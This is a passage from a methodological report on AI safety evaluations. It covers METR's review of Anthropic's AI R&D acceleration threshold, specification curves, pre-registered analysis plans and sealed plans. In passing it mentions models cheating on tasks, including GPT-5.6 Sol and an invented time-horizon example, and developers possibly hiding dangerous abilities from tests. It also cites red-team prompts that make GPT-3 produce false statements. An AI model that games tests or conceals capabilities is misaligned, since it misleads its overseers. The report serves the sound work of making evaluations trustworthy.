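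Bottleneck assessments depend on experts knowing which steps are hard, and the laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that they do. Growing cells was expected to be difficult because it relies on skills that people normally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters greatly overestimated how many people would complete the core tasks, predicting 12% of those without AI and 27% of those with it.

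### The wording of a threshold

A developer can also reach a verdict that is right but poorly supported. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded, partly from a survey of employees who used Claude Opus 4.6, that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its review, METR (2026) objected that the survey was small and had coarse answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence, but it agreed because of evidence that emerged later, including its own tests.

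METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could automate it. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a threshold for this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

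When a threshold is set at exactly 2, small differences in an estimate matter. In August, Anthropic published a report that said AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report gave a central estimate just under 2, which it described as more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases describe 1.97 accurately, but only "less than two" suggests that the threshold has not been crossed.

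The level of the threshold matters as much as the rounding. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites two of Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models. One reported a speed-up of 1.5 or more, and the other reported about 1.7. Anthropic's threshold is 2, but no experiment shows that the danger begins there. If Anthropic had set the threshold at 1.5, it would have had to treat these measurements as a crossing.

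A model can also cross a safety threshold without posing a serious danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

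### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The most detailed outside attempt to measure such an acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

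The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The table shows how METR's estimate of the acceleration changes with the analysis, using figures reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and by Brinsa.

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
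| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about difficulty. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa, so the fit gives little reason to prefer 1.9 to many of the other values. The estimates are all above 1, so they are reasonable evidence that progress has sped up, but much weaker evidence that it has doubled.

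METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The conclusion also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Adding the unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend.

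METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is a guess. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, models would not improve 12 times faster, because researchers still have to wait for experiments. If labour and compute for experiments have equal weights and compute stays fixed, a 12-fold increase in labour raises research output 3.5-fold (√12) when the elasticity of substitution is 1, but only 1.8-fold when it is 0.5. Cotra assumes an elasticity of 1 when she calculates that doubling overall progress implies a roughly tenfold speed-up of researchers'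 work.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold depends on several words in the policy. The policy compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained period, whereas METR's baseline is an average that may include an unusually slow stretch. If the fastest period was 20% above that average, an acceleration of 1.9 becomes 1.6. The threshold also concerns *overall* capabilities, while METR measured well-specified tasks. Other words make the threshold easier to cross, because Anthropic only has to *expect* a doubling and AI only has to be a *plausible* cause. If AI had to account for the whole doubling, METR's 80% would reduce a twofold acceleration to 1.8, which is below the threshold. A threshold based on full automation would give a clearer answer, because METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its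 own. The public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the current threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks it has, while Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Its reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a serious concern for anyone worried that AI research is moving too fast, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial interests. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case. He may be right, but METR also states that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations",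 and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain how to interpret it.

Outsiders therefore can't repeat METR's analysis with different choices, as they did with the time horizon. They also can't check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities because, according to Bot Mutiny, the company dropped that part of the review before METR reached a conclusion.

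## Running a specification curve

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) named multiverse analysis and pointed out that researchers can process the same raw data into many data sets, each of which may give a different result. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015), a working paper that became a journal article in 2020, introduced the specification curve and a test of whether chance could have produced the results.

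### The steps

1. State the question precisely enough that two people would agree on which analyses answer it. "How capable is this model?" is too vague, but "Is its 50% time horizon on software tasks above 40 hours?" will do.
2. List every choice between the raw data and the result, with the options for each. Include software defaults, which analysts often accept without noticing.
3. Keep only the options that are defensible and answer the same question. Simonsohn and colleagues also drop near-copies. Combinations need checking too. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, give the example of a strict rule for removing outliers and a complex statistical model, which may each be reasonable but give unstable results together in a small sample.
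4. Run every remaining combination, or a random sample if there are too many.
5. Plot the results in order of size, with marks underneath showing the options behind each one.
6. Find which choice explains most of the spread.
7. Test the whole curve against what chance would produce.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards if a model's 50% time horizon is above 40 hours. The model cheated in some runs, and the evaluator can count those runs as failures, discard them or count them as successes. The evaluator can also use all the tasks or only the private ones, and can fit a separate slope for each model or one slope for all models. That makes 12 specifications (3 × 2 × 2).

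| Time horizon | Cheating runs | Tasks | Slope | Above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 h | Failures | Private | Shared | No |
| 14 h | Failures | Private | Separate | No |
| 15 h | Failures | All | Shared | No |
| 20 h | Failures | All | Separate | No |
| 27 h | Discarded | Private | Shared | No |
| 36 h | Discarded | Private | Separate | No |
| 38 h | Discarded | All | Shared | No |
| 52 h | Discarded | All | Separate | Yes |
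| 60 h | Successes | Private | Shared | Yes |
| 85 h | Successes | Private | Separate | Yes |
| 90 h | Successes | All | Shared | Yes |
| 130 h | Successes | All | Separate | Yes |

Five of the 12 estimates (42%) are above the 40-hour threshold, and the treatment of cheating largely determines which ones. Each treatment has four estimates. None is above the threshold when cheating counts as failure, one is when the evaluator discards runs with cheating, and all four are when cheating counts as success. The choices of tasks and slopes matter much less. Three of the six estimates that use all tasks are above the threshold, compared with two of the six that use private tasks. The counts are the same for slopes, with three of six above the threshold for separate slopes and two of six for shared slopes.

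The evaluator can also measure how much of the spread each choice explains. On a logarithmic scale, which suits choices that multiply the horizon, the treatment of cheating accounts for about 90% of the variance, the task set for 6% and the slope for 4%. The evaluator would therefore learn more from closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks than from refining the curve.

A method that needs fewer estimates is to start from one standard specification and change a single choice at a time. Starting from the specification that gives 20 hours, this would produce four more estimates of 52, 130, 14 and 15 hours. These would suggest that discarding the cheating runs puts the model above the threshold, but the full table shows that this is true only with all tasks and separate slopes.

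### Testing the whole curve

Simonsohn and colleagues tried their test on a study that reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take those storms less seriously. Critics had published four letters arguing for different analyses. Simonsohn and colleagues found 1,728 reasonable specifications, with estimates ranging from one fewer death to 12 more. The effect was in the predicted direction in 1,704 of them but statistically significant in only 37.

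Shuffling the names among the hurricanes breaks any real link between names and deaths, so the shuffled data show what chance would produce. The test used 500 shuffled data sets, with all 1,728 specifications run on each. The real data had 37 significant specifications, and 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets had at least that many, which gives a p-value of 0.85. The real data therefore supported the claim no more than the shuffled data did.

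The test can also support a finding. In an experiment with fictitious job applications, employers called back applicants with distinctively Black names less often. This result was significant in 85 of 90 specifications, and the test's p-value was below 0.002. The evidence was less clear for a second claim from the same experiment, that these applicants gained less from a better CV. Its p-value depended on how Simonsohn and colleagues summarised the curve, which is another analyst degree of freedom. The p-value was 0.03 when they used the median effect and 0.162 when they counted significant results.

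When comparing two AI models, the evaluator can do the equivalent of shuffling by swapping the models' results at random within each task and recomputing the whole curve. This doesn't work for a threshold, because there is no second model to swap results with. The evaluator can instead redraw the tasks at random, as METR does for its confidence intervals, and recompute all 12 estimates each time. That gives each specification an interval, so readers can see both the sampling error and the effect of the analyst's choices.

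### Vaccaro's 2,430 specifications

Vaccaro used a much larger set of specifications to study anchoring in language models. The simulation combined nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), three anchor sizes, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the index Vaccaro used, zero means the anchor had no effect, and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The models' results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

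Vaccaro points out that a researcher could pick three models from different families that all show human-like anchoring and present them as a robustness check. This is a good reason to ask how many models a researcher tested, as well as how many the paper reports.

Some of the range may come from real differences between models, so a separate curve of 270 specifications for each model would be better evidence of how much the set-up matters. Vaccaro offers the simulation only to illustrate how far choices can move a conclusion, and makes no claim about whether language models are prone to anchoring.

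### Specifications that fail to run

*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three published studies in computational social science, using 144, 324 and 960 specifications. The first study's main finding, that countries which trade more with China publish more news about it, held up well. Every specification that ran gave a positive estimate, and about two-thirds of the estimates were larger than the original. The second study's finding, that schoolchildren tend to spend time with classmates who are about as helpful as they are, was much less robust. Only 47 of the 324 confidence intervals excluded zero.

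Many specifications produced no usable result. In the first study, some statistical models froze partway through. In the third, which classified sentences by German politicians, the language model Teuken left more than half of the text unclassified in every specification that used it. Another model, XLM-RoBERTa, failed completely in 36 cases. Linde and colleagues note that researchers often change settings until an analysis works, and rarely report the failed attempts.

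These failures can bias the results. In the third study, the share of unclassified text differed between parties, and the researchers were using the parties' political positions to explain the politicians' language. In the study of schoolchildren, between 3 and 12 of the 34 classrooms had a usable model, depending on the specification, and the estimates became less certain as that number fell.

AI evaluators face similar problems when runs crash or the scoring software can't read the format of a model's answer. Leaving the affected specifications out of the curve is no more neutral than discarding runs in which a model cheated. Linde and colleagues instead marked failed specifications on their plots and, for the third study, grouped the estimates by failure rate. It is also worthwhile to retry failed specifications, since when they ran each specification of the first study ten times, each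 one succeeded at least five times.

### Bad options and different questions

A specification curve can mislead if it includes options that are clearly worse than others. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) gives the example of five choices, each between a better and a worse option. If the analyst includes both options for every choice, only one of the 32 specifications, or 3%, is fully justified.

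They also simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation had a true effect of 0.20 on depression. Combining 19 measures of inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers gave 1,216 specifications with a median effect of 0.01. An analyst who trusted the median would have concluded that inflammation had no effect.

Del Giudice and Gangestad then kept only the options they could justify. Their one serious remaining doubt was whether to control for fatigue. If inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, controlling for it distorts the estimate. But if inflammation causes depression partly by causing fatigue, an analyst who wants only the direct effect should control for it. The data could not show which was right, so they ran two separate sets of six specifications. The median was 0.15 without the control, which was correct for these data, and −0.02 with it. A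 single median for all 12 would have hidden how much the estimate depended on this choice. Analysts face a similar problem when they decide whether to control for education in estimating AI's effect on young workers.

The invented time-horizon example has the same flaw. Its median of 37 hours, just below the threshold, is of little use because it combines answers to two different questions. Someone who wants to delegate work would count cheating as failure and get 11 to 20 hours, while a safety assessor who wants an upper bound would count it as success and get 60 to 130 hours. A real report should give each question its own curve.

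### Why specifications are not votes

The 42% in the example is the share of specifications that put the model above the threshold, not the probability that the model is above it. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, warns against this "illusion of probability", a term from earlier research on visualising these analyses. The share counts every specification equally, but some may be more likely to be right than others, and many are nearly the same analysis. Suppose the evaluator adds a second, almost identical rule for counting cheating as success, and it gives four more estimates above 40 hours. The share above the threshold rises from five in 12 to nine in 16, or 56%, although nobody has learned anything new about the model.

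Agreement between specifications can also be weak evidence, because they reuse the same data. In the study of job applications, employers favoured applicants without distinctively Black names in all 90 specifications. Yet the p-value for that agreement alone was 0.125, because specifications often agree on the direction of an effect even in shuffled data.

Another way to read a curve is to treat every result from a justified specification as possible, however rare. This is a sensible default for safety, where one credible estimate above a threshold is reason to investigate. But anyone who gets a poor specification onto the list can widen the range of results, so it matters a great deal who writes the list.

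### Who writes the list

Rohrer and colleagues describe a dispute in which two teams drew specification curves from the same three data sets on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One team concluded that any association was small. The other made different choices and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Del Giudice and Gangestad note that the first team had included more than 15,000 shortened measures of well-being, many of them unreliable, even though full questionnaires were available.

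An analyst can make a result look fragile by adding poor specifications, or robust by adding trivial ones. Linde and colleagues cite a political science study with 3.6 billion specifications, most of which a critic considered inferior. They also imagine an analyst who averages a billion observations a million times, each time leaving out a different observation close to the average. The results would agree almost perfectly, but only because the analyst had varied nothing important.

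Even careful analysts can find it hard to decide which options to include. The original study of German politicians used the language model that was most accurate on a test set, and by that standard every other model should have been left out. Linde and colleagues included other models anyway, partly because test-set accuracy doesn't show whether a model's mistakes affect all parties equally. An evaluator choosing an LLM judge faces the same decision, since the judge that agrees most often with human graders may still favour one of the models it is grading.

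Simonsohn and colleagues accept that the list depends on judgement, and think it should, because only experts can decide which analyses are valid. They argue that a curve still shows whether people disagree about what counts as valid or have reported different results from the same valid set. The hurricane study and its critics differed on which storms to include and how to handle property damage. But even with the study's own choices on both points, changing almost any other choice made the effect non-significant, so readers could judge the finding without settling the dispute. Simonsohn and colleagues add that selective reporting is harder to hide in a whole family of analyses than in one.

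Rohrer and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the original multiverse paper, defend the method more modestly. They compare it to the textbook formula for a standard error, which leaves out many sources of error but is still a useful baseline. They also find it useful for criticising published work, because the critic doesn't need to know which analyses the researchers tried. The method is probably most useful for finding which choice affects the result most, and least useful when an analyst reduces the curve to one number. Registering the list of specifications before seeing the results makes the list harder to tailor but doesn't improve the specifications on it.

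### What it costs

The amount of computation depends mainly on whether a choice comes before or after the model runs. All three choices in the invented example come afterwards, so a computer could produce the 12 estimates from stored results in minutes. Free software such as specr and Boba can run the combinations and draw the plot. Trying several prompts for an LLM judge takes more computation, because the judge has to grade every stored answer again, but the model being tested doesn't have to be rerun.

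Changing the harness, the model's prompt or the number of attempts requires new runs, which can be cheap for short questions but cost far more for long agentic tasks. Vaccaro's 2,430 specifications needed only 1,215 experimental set-ups, because both outlier rules applied to the same outputs, and the answers were short. At $50 for each of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects, one full run could cost up to $12,000. Twelve specifications requiring new runs could cost up to $144,000, not including payment for judging the work.

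An evaluator who can't run every specification in full can run every combination of the choices that need only stored outputs, and test the choices that need new model runs on a subset of tasks. If there are too many specifications, a random sample works well. With a sample of 200, an evaluator can estimate the share of specifications with results above a threshold to within about 7 percentage points, however many there are in total.

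Analysts can run a specification curve later only if the evaluator has kept enough data. With final scores alone, they cannot reconsider which runs involved cheating or try another judge. Vaccaro recommends archiving complete records of inputs and outputs, because a company may change how a model behaves without renaming it. After such a change, or once the company withdraws the model, nobody can recreate the missing outputs.

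## Writing and registering an analysis plan

An evaluator who keeps complete records can test other choices after the results are in. With pre-registration, the evaluator commits to the choices before there are any results to influence them. This matters most for the choices that decide the verdict. In the invented example of a 40-hour threshold, an evaluator who chooses how to treat cheating after seeing the results largely determines the verdict by that choice.

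### What the plan has to fix

The table shows what a plan for that evaluation might contain. The entries are invented and suit a safety assessor who wants a cautious upper bound.

| Choice | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version identifier and dates of access |
| Prompts | Full text of every prompt, in an attached file |
| Harness | Version number, tools and memory settings |
| Budget | $50 and 24 hours per attempt |
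| Runs | Six attempts at each of 150 tasks |
| Grading | Automatic tests, with two people reviewing disputed passes |
| Refusals | Rerun once, then count as failures |
| Cheating | Count as success, using a written definition, and report the other two treatments as well |
| Exclusions | Only runs that crashed because of the evaluator's equipment |
| Main outcome | 50% time horizon on all tasks, with a separate slope for each model |
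| Decision rule | Apply stronger safeguards by default |
| Result that would change the verdict | A 95% interval entirely below 40 hours |

The last two rows are easy to leave out. If the estimate is 30 hours, with an interval from 15 to 60, the model passes a rule that only requires the estimate to be below 40 hours, but it doesn't pass the rule in the table. If the evaluator can't name a result that would change the verdict, there is little point in running the test.

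The number of runs also limits what the evaluator can claim later. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the types of harm, the sampling method, the decision criteria and the rate of harmful behaviour the test should be able to detect. If a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations, an evaluator who tries 100 has a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour (0.99¹⁰⁰). It takes about 300 conversations to reduce that chance to 5%. An evaluator who plans only 100 therefore can't claim that misbehaviour is rarer than 1% just because none appeared.

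### PREP-Eval, phase by phase

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, divide an evaluation into six phases, adapted from a 1990s standard for data-mining projects.

1. Goals. The team states why it is running the evaluation, then turns that purpose into technical objectives, such as a metric and an acceptable width for the confidence interval. It also lists its resources, risks and assumptions.
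2. Design. The team compares the available methods, justifies its choice by more than popularity, and specifies the analysis.
3. Plan. The team writes a timetable, circulates the plan for comment and registers it in a time-stamped repository, either publicly or privately.
4. Data collection. The team pilots the setup, runs the full experiment and cleans the data.
5. Analysis. The team explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and checks its assumptions.
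6. Review. The team draws its conclusions and files a final report alongside the original plan, explaining any deviations.

In the protocol, the pilot comes after registration, so the first plan will often need changes. A team can register these in a dated amendment after the pilot and before the full run. The protocol also lets the team change its exclusion criteria in phase 5, after looking at the data, as long as it documents the change. Readers can then see what changed, but the results may still have influenced the team's decision, so the final report should also include the result under the original criteria.

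Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol by writing a plan after the fact for an older study, in which researchers trained a program to write prompts that make GPT-3 produce false statements. Under the plan, the study succeeds if more than 70% of the completions are false and the prompts are reasonably diverse. The program's prompts led to false statements 74% of the time, compared with 30% for ordinary prompts. But with only 100 prompts, the 95% interval around 74% runs from about 65% to 83%, and the plan doesn't specify whether the whole interval has to be above 70%. It's also unclear whether the prompts were diverse enough, because most were about American politicians or Russia and there was no measure of diversity. A sentence or two in the plan about how to treat the interval and measure diversity would have resolved both ambiguities.

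Carro and colleagues don't explain how to use the results to decide whether to deploy a model, so a safety evaluator has to add the decision rule. They also say the protocol is less suited to uplift trials, for which researchers can use established methods from psychology and the social sciences.

### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro designed a template for behavioural experiments on AI agents, but most of it also works for capability tests. It requires more detail about the model than PREP-Eval does. Researchers using it give the model's full identifier (such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4"), the date of access, the exact prompts, the randomness settings and the limits on tokens and retries. They also specify in advance the version and prompt of any LLM judge.

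Researchers also have to disclose their pilot runs, including how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether the results shaped their hypotheses. Suppose a researcher tries 15 prompts that have no real effect, each with an independent 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one prompt appears to work is 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵). If the researcher registers that prompt and tests it on new questions, the false-positive rate returns to 5%, but a test on the pilot questions will probably repeat the lucky result.

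The template separates confirmatory analyses, which test a hypothesis, from exploratory ones, which look for new hypotheses. For confirmatory analyses, researchers name the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule in advance. They can explore freely if they label the results as exploratory. If they plan to check robustness across several models or prompts, they list them all in advance and report every result. The template allows designs with several stages if the plan states the rules for moving between them. For example, researchers could commit to adding 500 tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, and to using harder questions if it is above 90%.

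Two categories may be too few for a project that keeps adding experiments. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) uses three: choices declared before any data existed, choices declared before the relevant data but after other data, and choices made after seeing the results. The researchers designed one experiment in the middle category because a training run had gone wrong, but they set its target before repeating the run.

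### Which AI evaluators use such plans

Among the large evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has described the practice closest to registering an analysis plan. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) explains that staff design, review and approve the experiments, and draft the report, before they get access to a model. The plan covers the tasks, baselines, scoring, guidelines for elicitation and the kind of headline claims to expect. It doesn't cover the final prompts, tool setup or model settings, because staff tune these after they get access. AISI calls this "preregistration", but it is an internal procedure, so outsiders can't compare the results with the plan. At the time, AISI was still working towards defining in advance which results would put a model above a capability threshold.

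Neither METR nor Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for studying AI systems, appears to publish registered plans for its model evaluations, though either may use internal ones. They have faced little outside pressure to publish such plans. *Reproducibility* (2025) noted that AI research venues did not require pre-registration.

In one public example, Gringras (2026) registered *IatroBench*, a medical safety benchmark, with the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public repository. The benchmark tests whether models withhold information from patients that they would give to doctors. In one scenario, a patient is running out of an anxiety drug, can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks and asks how to reduce the dose safely. In another version, a psychiatrist asks about the same case. Each answer is scored from 0 to 4 for harmful omissions. The gap is the patient's score minus the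 doctor's, so a positive gap means that the patient got the less helpful answer.

For one model, GPT-5.2, the result reversed depending on how blank answers were treated. It returned no text for 33.2% of the doctors' questions and none of the patients', nearly always because it had reached the 2,048-token limit. Excluding blank answers, as the registered plan specified, gives a gap of +0.41. Counting them as the worst possible omission makes the gap negative, which would suggest that GPT-5.2 served patients better than doctors. Gringras reports both results, and the plan shows that he had committed to the first.

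Gringras discloses that he also departed from the plan. He had said he would not use pilot data in the main analysis, but 540 of the 785 scores in his more detailed evaluation came from a pilot. The average gap for the other five models was +0.38 in that evaluation and +0.22 when scored by a separate AI judge, whose scores he and another doctor had checked on a sample. The direction of the finding is therefore more certain than its size.

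*Qistas* (2026), a registered protocol for testing models' fairness, has a stricter decision rule. The researchers run each model through the whole test twice and accept a hypothesis only if the result is significant both times. If the runs were independent, this would cut a 5% false-positive rate to 0.25%, but it would also cut an 80% chance of detecting a real effect to 64%. That trade-off is reasonable when the main worry is a false accusation of bias, but not in a test of dangerous abilities, where missing a real danger is usually worse than a false alarm. Both runs use the same questions, so the second mainly guards against randomness in the model's answers.

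### What registration has done in other sciences

The strongest evidence comes from registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of this gap of 52 percentage points may arise because researchers choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, but it is hard to explain the whole gap that way.

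Clinical trials show a similar change over time. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large US government-funded trials of drugs or dietary supplements to treat or prevent cardiovascular disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and Vaccaro notes that it now has over half a million entries. Other things changed too, including the standard treatments that new drugs had to beat, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

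Registration does not make researchers follow their plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) compared the registered and reported outcomes of every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. In 58 of the 67 trials, the researchers had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The registrations made these changes detectable, but the journals' reviewers had evidently not looked for them or had let them pass.

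Some research has found little benefit from pre-registration. *Preregistration in Practice* (van den Akker and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered. The pre-registered studies had larger samples, but not fewer positive results or smaller effects. Vaccaro incorrectly cites this paper as evidence that pre-registration leads to more null results and smaller effects.

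The contrast with registered reports suggests that date-stamping a plan does little by itself. Registered reports also require outsiders to review the plan and include a commitment to publish whatever the result. An AI company that registers a plan privately and publishes only if the result is good has neither safeguard.

### Unforeseen behaviour and elicitation

One objection to analysis plans is that models behave in ways no plan could have foreseen, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated so often. Vaccaro and Carro et al. both reply that a team may depart from its plan if it explains why. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) put its predictions, pass criteria, prompts and grading scripts in one file before data collection, and leaves that file unedited even if it turns out to contain a mistake. A useful log of deviations gives the date,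 the reason, what the team had already seen and the result under both the old and new rules. The plan can also name someone to classify unexpected behaviour without knowing how the classification would affect the verdict.

Elicitation is harder to plan because its purpose is to discover which prompts and tools work. The usual solution is to use separate sets of tasks for elicitation and the final test, as AISI does. Staff can experiment freely on the first set, freeze the best setup and then run it on the second. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, followed this procedure for each model. The researchers also changed some rules between models. Llama-3.1-8B failed the original validation checks but passed the revised ones. The researchers recorded the revision before running the test, so readers can see that the checks were adapted for later models.

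A plan can also set the amount of elicitation effort, such as 40 hours of staff time, and a rule for when to stop. Otherwise, an evaluator can stop while the score is still low if they want a low score, or keep going if they want a high one.

### Plans for a test that lasts a week

Evaluators often have only days with a model before its release. In 2024, AISI estimated that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting, and that the most thorough testing takes several weeks. AISI wrote plans and draft reports in advance to leave less work for the pre-release period. Carro and colleagues, however, caution that their protocol may be counterproductive on very short timelines and for routine tests whose methods and criteria are already standard.

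The two positions are compatible. A team can't go through six phases in a week, but most safety evaluators run similar tests on one model after another. They can write the full plan once, then register a short amendment for each release that lists the model's version, the access dates and any changes to the plan.

### Sealed plans and held-out tasks

A public plan could help a developer train its model to do well on the test or hide a dangerous ability. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. As a compromise, an evaluator can seal the plan by registering it privately or publishing only its hash, a short code calculated from the file. The hash changes if anyone alters the text. The evaluator then releases the plan once the results are out.

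*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) describes a plan of this kind. The researchers registered it with OSF on 3 November 2026, under an embargo until July 2027 or publication, whichever came first, and recorded the file's hash. The plan allowed them to change the graphics card and its driver once before the replication began, and any later change would stop the run.

An evaluator could still seal several plans and reveal only the one that fits the results. A hash on the evaluator's own website doesn't prevent this, but a registry can if it lists every plan the evaluator has filed and opens each one automatically when its embargo ends.

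The evaluator can also publish the plan and keep only the tasks secret. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes that independent bodies hold such tasks and control access to them. But an evaluator testing a company's private model usually has to send the tasks to the company's servers, where staff could read them. AISI suggests asking companies to guarantee they will not log the tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators poorly and explores cryptography and specialised hardware as alternatives.

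### Showing that the plan came first

An AI experiment can cost so little that researchers could run it in secret before registering it, which is hard to do with a whole medical trial. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports a registered study with a total computing cost of under $5. Its researchers disclosed that they had already seen one model's scores on two benchmarks when they registered their plan, but readers have to trust that they had seen nothing else. The date stamp should come from someone else, because a record in version-control software such as git is weak proof on its own when the owner can rewrite the history.

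The economist John Horton and colleagues argue that pre-registration has little benefit when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that cheap reruns are why it is needed. Vaccaro's template includes a signed statement that data collection has not begun. A dishonest researcher can still sign it, but risks more if caught.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register a plan along with rules for which future models qualify, then run the test on the first qualifying model to come out. This offers a stronger guarantee because nobody outside the developer can tune the setup to a model that is not yet available. For the models in the study, the average wait was 14.5 days.

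Thomas and colleagues tested the idea with 20 models and 11 setups on two tasks where there was nothing to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020. In the other, they compared the calories in 100 pairs of daily food logs, where the second day was no more likely than the first to have fewer calories. When a setup produced a false finding with one model, the finding disappeared with the next model in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second. The researchers then registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026. Grok 4.20, which came out six days later, did not reproduce six of the previous model's seven false findings.

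The food-log result doesn't show that a prompt tuned to exploit one model will fail on the next. Thomas and colleagues counted a false finding whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so about 69% of its false findings would disappear on the next attempt by chance. The observed figure was 73%. The result still supports testing on something new.

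Evaluators who have to judge the current model can't wait for the next one, but those outside the developer can get much the same protection by registering their plan before they receive access. A developer testing its own model can't offer this assurance as easily, because its staff have been using the model throughout training.

### A registered choice can still be a bad one

Registering a choice only shows that the evaluator made it before seeing the results. In IatroBench, the limit of 2,048 tokens produced GPT-5.2's blank answers and cut off four of Claude Opus's five replies to the psychiatrist mid-sentence. Registering the limit would not have made it high enough. A company could also register a lenient scoring rule, or a prompt it knows will make its model look safe, and then follow the plan perfectly. A good test of a plan is whether a sceptical reader would have accepted it before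 knowing the result.

When several options are defensible, Vaccaro suggests registering a set of specifications with a rule for combining them. In the time-horizon example, the evaluator could commit to running all 12 specifications and applying stronger safeguards if any gives more than 40 hours. Outside reviewers should see the list before the test, as they do for registered reports, because at that stage nobody knows which options will raise or lower the result.

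## Giving the same question to several teams

An analysis plan contains only the options that somebody thought of, even if outsiders review it carefully. Several teams working independently will usually think of more. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) expect pre-registration to stop researchers from choosing the most flattering analysis, but not to make different researchers choose the same one.

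Multi-team replication comes in three designs, which differ in what the teams share.

| Design | What the teams share | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
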